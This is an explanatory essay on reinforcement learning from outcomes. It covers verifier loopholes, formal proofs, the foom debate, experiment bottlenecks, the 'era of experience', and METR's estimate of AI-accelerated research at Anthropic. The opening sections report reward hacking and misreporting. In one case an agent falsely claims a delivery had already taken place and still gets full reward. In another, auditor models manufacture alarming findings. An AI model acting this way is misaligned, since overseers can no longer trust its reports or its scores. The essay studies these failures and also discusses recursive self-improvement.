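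People have to notice a gap between the measure and the goal before they can close it, and that takes work. If a shortcut makes up one in 1,000 accepted attempts, a reviewer must read about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. At the growth rate in the example, the shortcut would make up more than half of the accepted attempts after six more rounds. Language models can do much of this reading, and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* cites evidence that they detect suspicious attempts more reliably when they compare several than when they read each one alone. Someone still has to decide whether an unusual solution is a shortcut or a legitimate way to solve the problem.

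Automatically generated environments need the same attention. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes one in which an agent has to deliver an audio clip and its first delivery is rejected. In one attempt the agent acknowledged the error, and in another it claimed that the delivery had already taken place. It later delivered the clip in both attempts and received full reward each time, because the generated verifier checked the clip, the receipt and the final state but not the agent's messages. Checking the messages would close this gap, but it would require judging whether a message is true, which is harder than looking up a receipt.

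Replacing one faulty reward can also lead to another. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to find hidden bad behaviour in other models. Under their first two rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge model compare pairs of investigations, and added target models with no hidden bad behaviour so that false alarms would lower the reward. This worked much better, but people first had to notice what was wrong with the two earlier designs.

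People therefore have to keep repairing the checker, which takes back some of the labour that outcome rewards were supposed to save. This is still far less work than writing a solution to every problem, since one repair applies to millions of later attempts. But the repairs continue after the checker is built, because a stronger model will find gaps that a weaker one couldn't use. Each of KataGo's defences against the ring attack likewise held only until an adversary found a new variation.

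### Proof checkers and the right theorem

These problems are much smaller when the checker is exact. A test suite tries a program on only a few inputs, while Lean checks every step of a proof. Developers still have to close some loopholes, but there are few of them and experts know most. For example, Lean accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning, so a training program has to reject any proof that contains it. A developer who trains on formal proofs can therefore use far more computing power before the score stops being a good measure of the goal.

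The remaining gap is between the formal statement and what someone meant by it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal version leaves out the word "positive", then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a solution, and a system can disprove it in one line. If the formal version's assumptions contradict each other, a system can prove any conclusion from them. Lean would correctly accept both proofs. Badly translated problems did little harm to AlphaProof's training, but they are a problem for a mathematician who needs a proof of the original statement.

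The same gap appears when a developer asks for a program with a proof that it works. Suppose the program should sort a list, and the formal requirement is only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With both conditions, no incorrect sorting program can pass, however long a model searches for one.

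## Does learning without human data mean capability can rise very fast?

AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman Go in about three days, without studying a single human game. Some people expect AI to do the same in other fields. Their argument has three premises:

1. Human knowledge is no ceiling. A system that learns from the results of its own attempts can become better than anyone who could have taught it.
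2. Practice runs at machine speed. A computer can make millions of attempts in the time a person takes to make a few.
3. One simple method works in many domains, so developers don't have to build up special expertise for each one.

All this is true of board games. If it is also true of most other kinds of work, AI could go from below human level to far above it within months or even days, in one field after another. People disagree about how much other work is like a board game, and about whether AI research is enough like one for AI to speed up its own development.

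### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that AI capability could rise suddenly. He and the economist Robin Hanson debated a scenario called "foom", in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving itself, and soon surpasses people. Hanson expected slower growth because he thought a capable AI would need a lot of knowledge about each field and many specialised parts, which many companies across the economy would have to supply. Yudkowsky thought the basic design of the system could matter more.

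Yudkowsky published *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* in October 2017, the same month DeepMind published its results. He counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate, that AI capability can rise very fast, or "foom". People had developed Go tactics over centuries and taught them to children from an early age, and AlphaGo Zero played better without learning any of them. It was also simple, so DeepMind hadn't needed parts from a wide market of suppliers. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than one. Yudkowsky had mostly based his case for foom on AI improving itself, but this jump happened without self-improvement.

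Hanson replied that an economy run by AI could well grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could overtake the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that far outdo people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as one more. Most useful software combines a great many such tools, and the hard part is managing the combination, so he didn't think one new tool was much evidence of how close anyone was to broad ability. Averaging over all fields, he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

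One test between them is whether AI systems have become broader without becoming much more complicated, and Yudkowsky did better on it. He later wrote that systems had begun to generalise with much less complexity than even he had expected, and had improved quickly with more computing power. Hanson's estimate of centuries looks much less plausible now. But Yudkowsky also revised his own view, writing that if capability can rise this much without self-improvement, AI might stay for a while at levels that are impressive but not superintelligent before any foom begins.

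The systems that generalised were language models, which got their breadth from a large part of what people have written, whereas AlphaGo Zero had discarded human knowledge. This fits both Yudkowsky's view that a simple design can achieve a lot and Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters. Nobody has yet built a system that is as broad as a language model and as self-taught as AlphaGo Zero.

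The length of a training run is also a poor measure of the pace of research. Tesauro's backgammon program learned by self-play in the early 1990s, and researchers took about 25 more years to develop the method that AlphaGo Zero used in its three-day training run.

### Going beyond what people know

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the best-known recent case for learning without human examples in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't take AI far beyond them in fields such as science. They expect developers to run out of human data that could still improve a strong model. Human data also doesn't contain theorems that nobody has thought of yet.

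Silver and Sutton make the same argument about human judgement. If an expert scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. They therefore want grounded rewards, which depend on what actually happens. For example, a person's rating of a cake is grounded if they have eaten it, but not if they have only read the recipe. They also suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past those ideas by making predictions and testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same.

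There is strong evidence that AI can go beyond human knowledge where a program can check the result. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more.

There is also some evidence that training on outcomes has sped up AI progress more generally. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The apparent cause is reasoning models, which developers train heavily on outcomes. The mathematics index is weaker evidence about AI in general than the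 other two, because mathematics is the subject in which answers are easiest to check.

None of this shows how fast a system can improve once it has passed human level. A system with no upper limit on its ability may still improve slowly if each attempt takes a long time.

### Waiting for the result

AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games in three days. Suppose a system had to learn from laboratory experiments instead, each of which takes a day. If N is the number of attempts, d the time each one takes and m the number that can run at once, the total time is

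T = N × d / m.

Running 1,000 experiments at a time, the laboratory would take 4,900 days, or over 13 years, to complete 4.9 million. To finish in three days, it would have to run more than 1.6 million at once.

More equipment speeds up learning by trial and error only up to a point, because the system has to see some results before it can choose better attempts. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games between tests of new networks, so its 4.9 million games made up 196 rounds. If each round instead consisted of one-day laboratory experiments and had to wait for the one before, 196 rounds would take 196 days, however much equipment the laboratory had.

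| Time for one attempt | 4.9 million attempts, 1,000 at a time | 196 rounds, unlimited equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds (roughly one of AlphaGo Zero's games) | 4.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| 1 hour | 204 days | 8 days |
| 1 day | 13.4 years | 196 days |
| 1 year | 4,900 years | 196 years |

Training language models depends on quick feedback too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took about 198 hours, an average of 69 seconds each. If every update had needed to wait a day for its rewards, the run would have taken 28 years.

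Silver and Sutton accept this limit. They point out that a new drug still needs trials in patients, even if AI designed it, and nobody can complete those trials overnight. They suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI could improve itself.

Yudkowsky had expected this kind of objection. He conceded in 2017 that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that people needed centuries to learn the game even though nothing in it was hidden from them. He argued that slow thinking held them back, rather than a wait for experiments, and that an AI can think much faster. If people believed that even a very fast thinker can't learn some facts about the world quickly, he asked them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

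How much faster thinking helps depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose a share w of a research project goes on waiting for results and the rest on thinking, and AI does the thinking s times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments goes only about twice as fast, and one that spends a tenth of its time waiting goes about nine times as fast. A mathematician who never waits for an experiment gets the full factor of 100. This calculation assumes that the AI runs the same experiments a person would. If it chooses better ones, it may need fewer, which would also reduce the waiting.

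The AI might also need far fewer attempts than AlphaGo Zero did, because it wouldn't start from random weights. In Adhinarta and colleagues' experiment, a pretrained model improved greatly at chemistry questions in 200 updates. At one update a day, that would take under seven months. But those questions had known answers, and a model looking for unknown answers may need many more attempts.

#### Simulators

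A simulator can replace a slow experiment. An aircraft designer can test a thousand wings on a computer in the time it takes to build one. If the simulator is exact, as a program for the rules of Go is, practice on it is as good as practice on the real thing. Most simulators are only approximate, and their errors cause trouble in two ways.

Small errors in a simulator add up. If it predicts each step of a process correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a 100-step process entirely right only 37% of the time.

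The other is that a search for the best result in a simulator also favours results that the simulator overestimates. As an example of a grounded reward, Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI could look for stronger materials using measurements from a materials simulator. Suppose it simulates 10,000 materials whose true strengths average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring material will typically score about 154, but its true strength will average only about 127, because half of its apparent advantage comes from simulator error. RL searches much harder than this, because it can keep moving towards whatever kind of material the simulator overestimates, as it does with a faulty checker.

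The search is still useful, since a material with a strength of 127 is much better than average. A laboratory could make the 50 best candidates, measure them, and use the results to correct the simulator. But the measurements can be made only as fast as the laboratory can work.

Developers can also train a system to tolerate a simulator's errors. Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot arm, for example, did better in the real world after they added small random errors to the simulation. This works when developers know roughly what the simulator gets wrong.

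Sutton doubts that simulators can ever replace the real world. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed set out their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate, and the agent will have to keep correcting it. They call synthetic data, which AI developers generate instead of collecting, "a big mistake". Results in mathematics and programming are evidence against such a broad judgement, since AlphaProof learned mainly from problems and proofs that programs had generated. Their argument is stronger for biology or robotics, where no one has an exact set of rules to program.

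### Work that no program can mark

AlphaZero used one method for three games, but it needed a separate network for each. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the self-taught systems of that period never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended real-world problems. Language models are much broader. RL in one subject sometimes improves their performance in another, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments it harmed performance about as easily.

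If outcome training mainly improves work that a program can mark, models should do better on benchmarks than in ordinary jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark itself. They therefore gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

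A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so benchmark scores didn't predict this difference. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

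The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. The obvious way to extend outcome training to tasks like these is to have a model grade the work, but a model with that preference would reward the habits that Epoch's staff marked down.

The gap can change, though. If the two rounds of the test are comparable, one new version of Claude Fable gained about 17 points. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

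Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the slowness of people and organisations to change how they work will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. One would expect a growing gap if developers train mostly on what they can check, but it could also have other causes. For example, open-ended work often depends on knowing an organisation's habits and past decisions, and a model may not have that information.

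People also keep learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether finished models can do the same as they repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, Epoch had seen little evidence that they learned from experience. A developer who trained a model on the game with RL would probably see it improve, but would have to set up that training for each new task, whereas a person can learn just by doing the task.

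### The bet on experience

Silver and Sutton think AI can overcome these limits by learning continually from the real world. A typical language model today carries little or nothing over from one request to the next. They want agents whose experience continues for years, so that they could pursue goals such as learning a language or finding a new material, and accept a setback now for a better result later. These agents would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as text. They would predict the consequences of their actions with a learned model of the world, somewhat as MuZero did in games. They might also stop reasoning in human language if they found something more efficient.

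The rewards would come from things that people already measure, such as costs, exam results, heart rates or energy use. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit each user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user seems unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the reward. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning in this way.

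This would let outcome training reach tasks that have no answer key, but it makes the problem of faulty measures harder. An agent could raise a step count without making anyone healthier. Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct the reward as problems appear, as they do when employees learn to game a target, but they admit that this gives no guarantee. Correcting the reward this way is also slow. A user may need months to notice that a fitness plan isn't working, so the agent gets one such lesson in the time a Go program gets millions of results.

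Their paper contains an argument but no new experiments. In 2025 they thought the change was imminent because existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a good enough foundation. Each of them has since started a company.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London and aims to reach superintelligence through RL. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round of any European start-up. In September it hired several people who had worked on game-playing systems at DeepMind. In June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a company with "grand ambitions and no product" and reported that it had chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power.

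Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. They want to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns continually and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Cole (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that their algorithms learn from each experience as it arrives, without storing or replaying it, and that the company is at its earliest stages.

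Neither company has yet produced a result that would show whether the approach works outside games. Investors have confidence in Silver, but their money isn't evidence of how fast such a system would learn. The two founders no longer seem to agree on what is missing. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's claim that the foundation was already there. If his current view is right, someone has to find those new ideas before learning from experience can speed up progress.

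### AI research as a task for AI

AI might learn to make that kind of discovery. In AI research, a program can check many of the results, such as whether a change makes training faster, whether code passes its tests, and whether a model's error falls. It is harder for a program to check whether a research question is worth asking, or whether a benchmark measures anything useful. In what it calls a first attempt, Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far it thinks current AI automates that task.

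If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results could speed it up further. This is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Yudkowsky's argument for foom. It would require AI to be good at the work that produces better AI, but not at every kind of work.

#### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure depends a lot on the method, as the details in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About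 Twice as Fast* (2026) show:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

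METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level without that help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

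Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

If the pace of progress doubles once and stays there, three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it doubles every year, reaching two, four and then eight times the old pace, three years bring 14 years' worth. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that what he calls a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that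 bottlenecks may appear. One year of data can't show whether the pace has doubled once or will keep doubling.

On the same day, METR published a second report on Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

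#### More code and more research

Raw output can overstate the speed-up. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because programming is only part of the job and people tend to write more code for each result when code is easier to produce. But he calculates that if each line of code is as useful as before, coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done under every economic model he tried. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

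Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to an October report described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

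Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account a few weeks later. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The situation may have changed quickly, or he may have used the term more loosely than the report did. The October figures are better evidence because they are measurements, but they may already be out of date.

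#### How much of this comes from outcome training?

METR's 80% is an estimate of how much AI has helped, however developers trained it. Anthropic's models learned from both human text and rewards, and the estimate doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't measure what learning without human data can do.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than anything else. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. Better algorithms can include better RL, pretraining and use of data, so we can't tell from his claim how much outcome rewards contributed.

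Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. These tests delay AI research much as laboratory experiments delay other sciences. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments, and a convincing test of a new training method takes 1,000 chips for a day. The company can test 100 ideas a day, whether its researchers and AI systems propose 200 or 200,000. AI could still speed up the work by choosing the most promising 100, or by finding smaller tests that predict the results of larger ones. But Khatri and colleagues' experiments showed that short runs can favour the wrong method.
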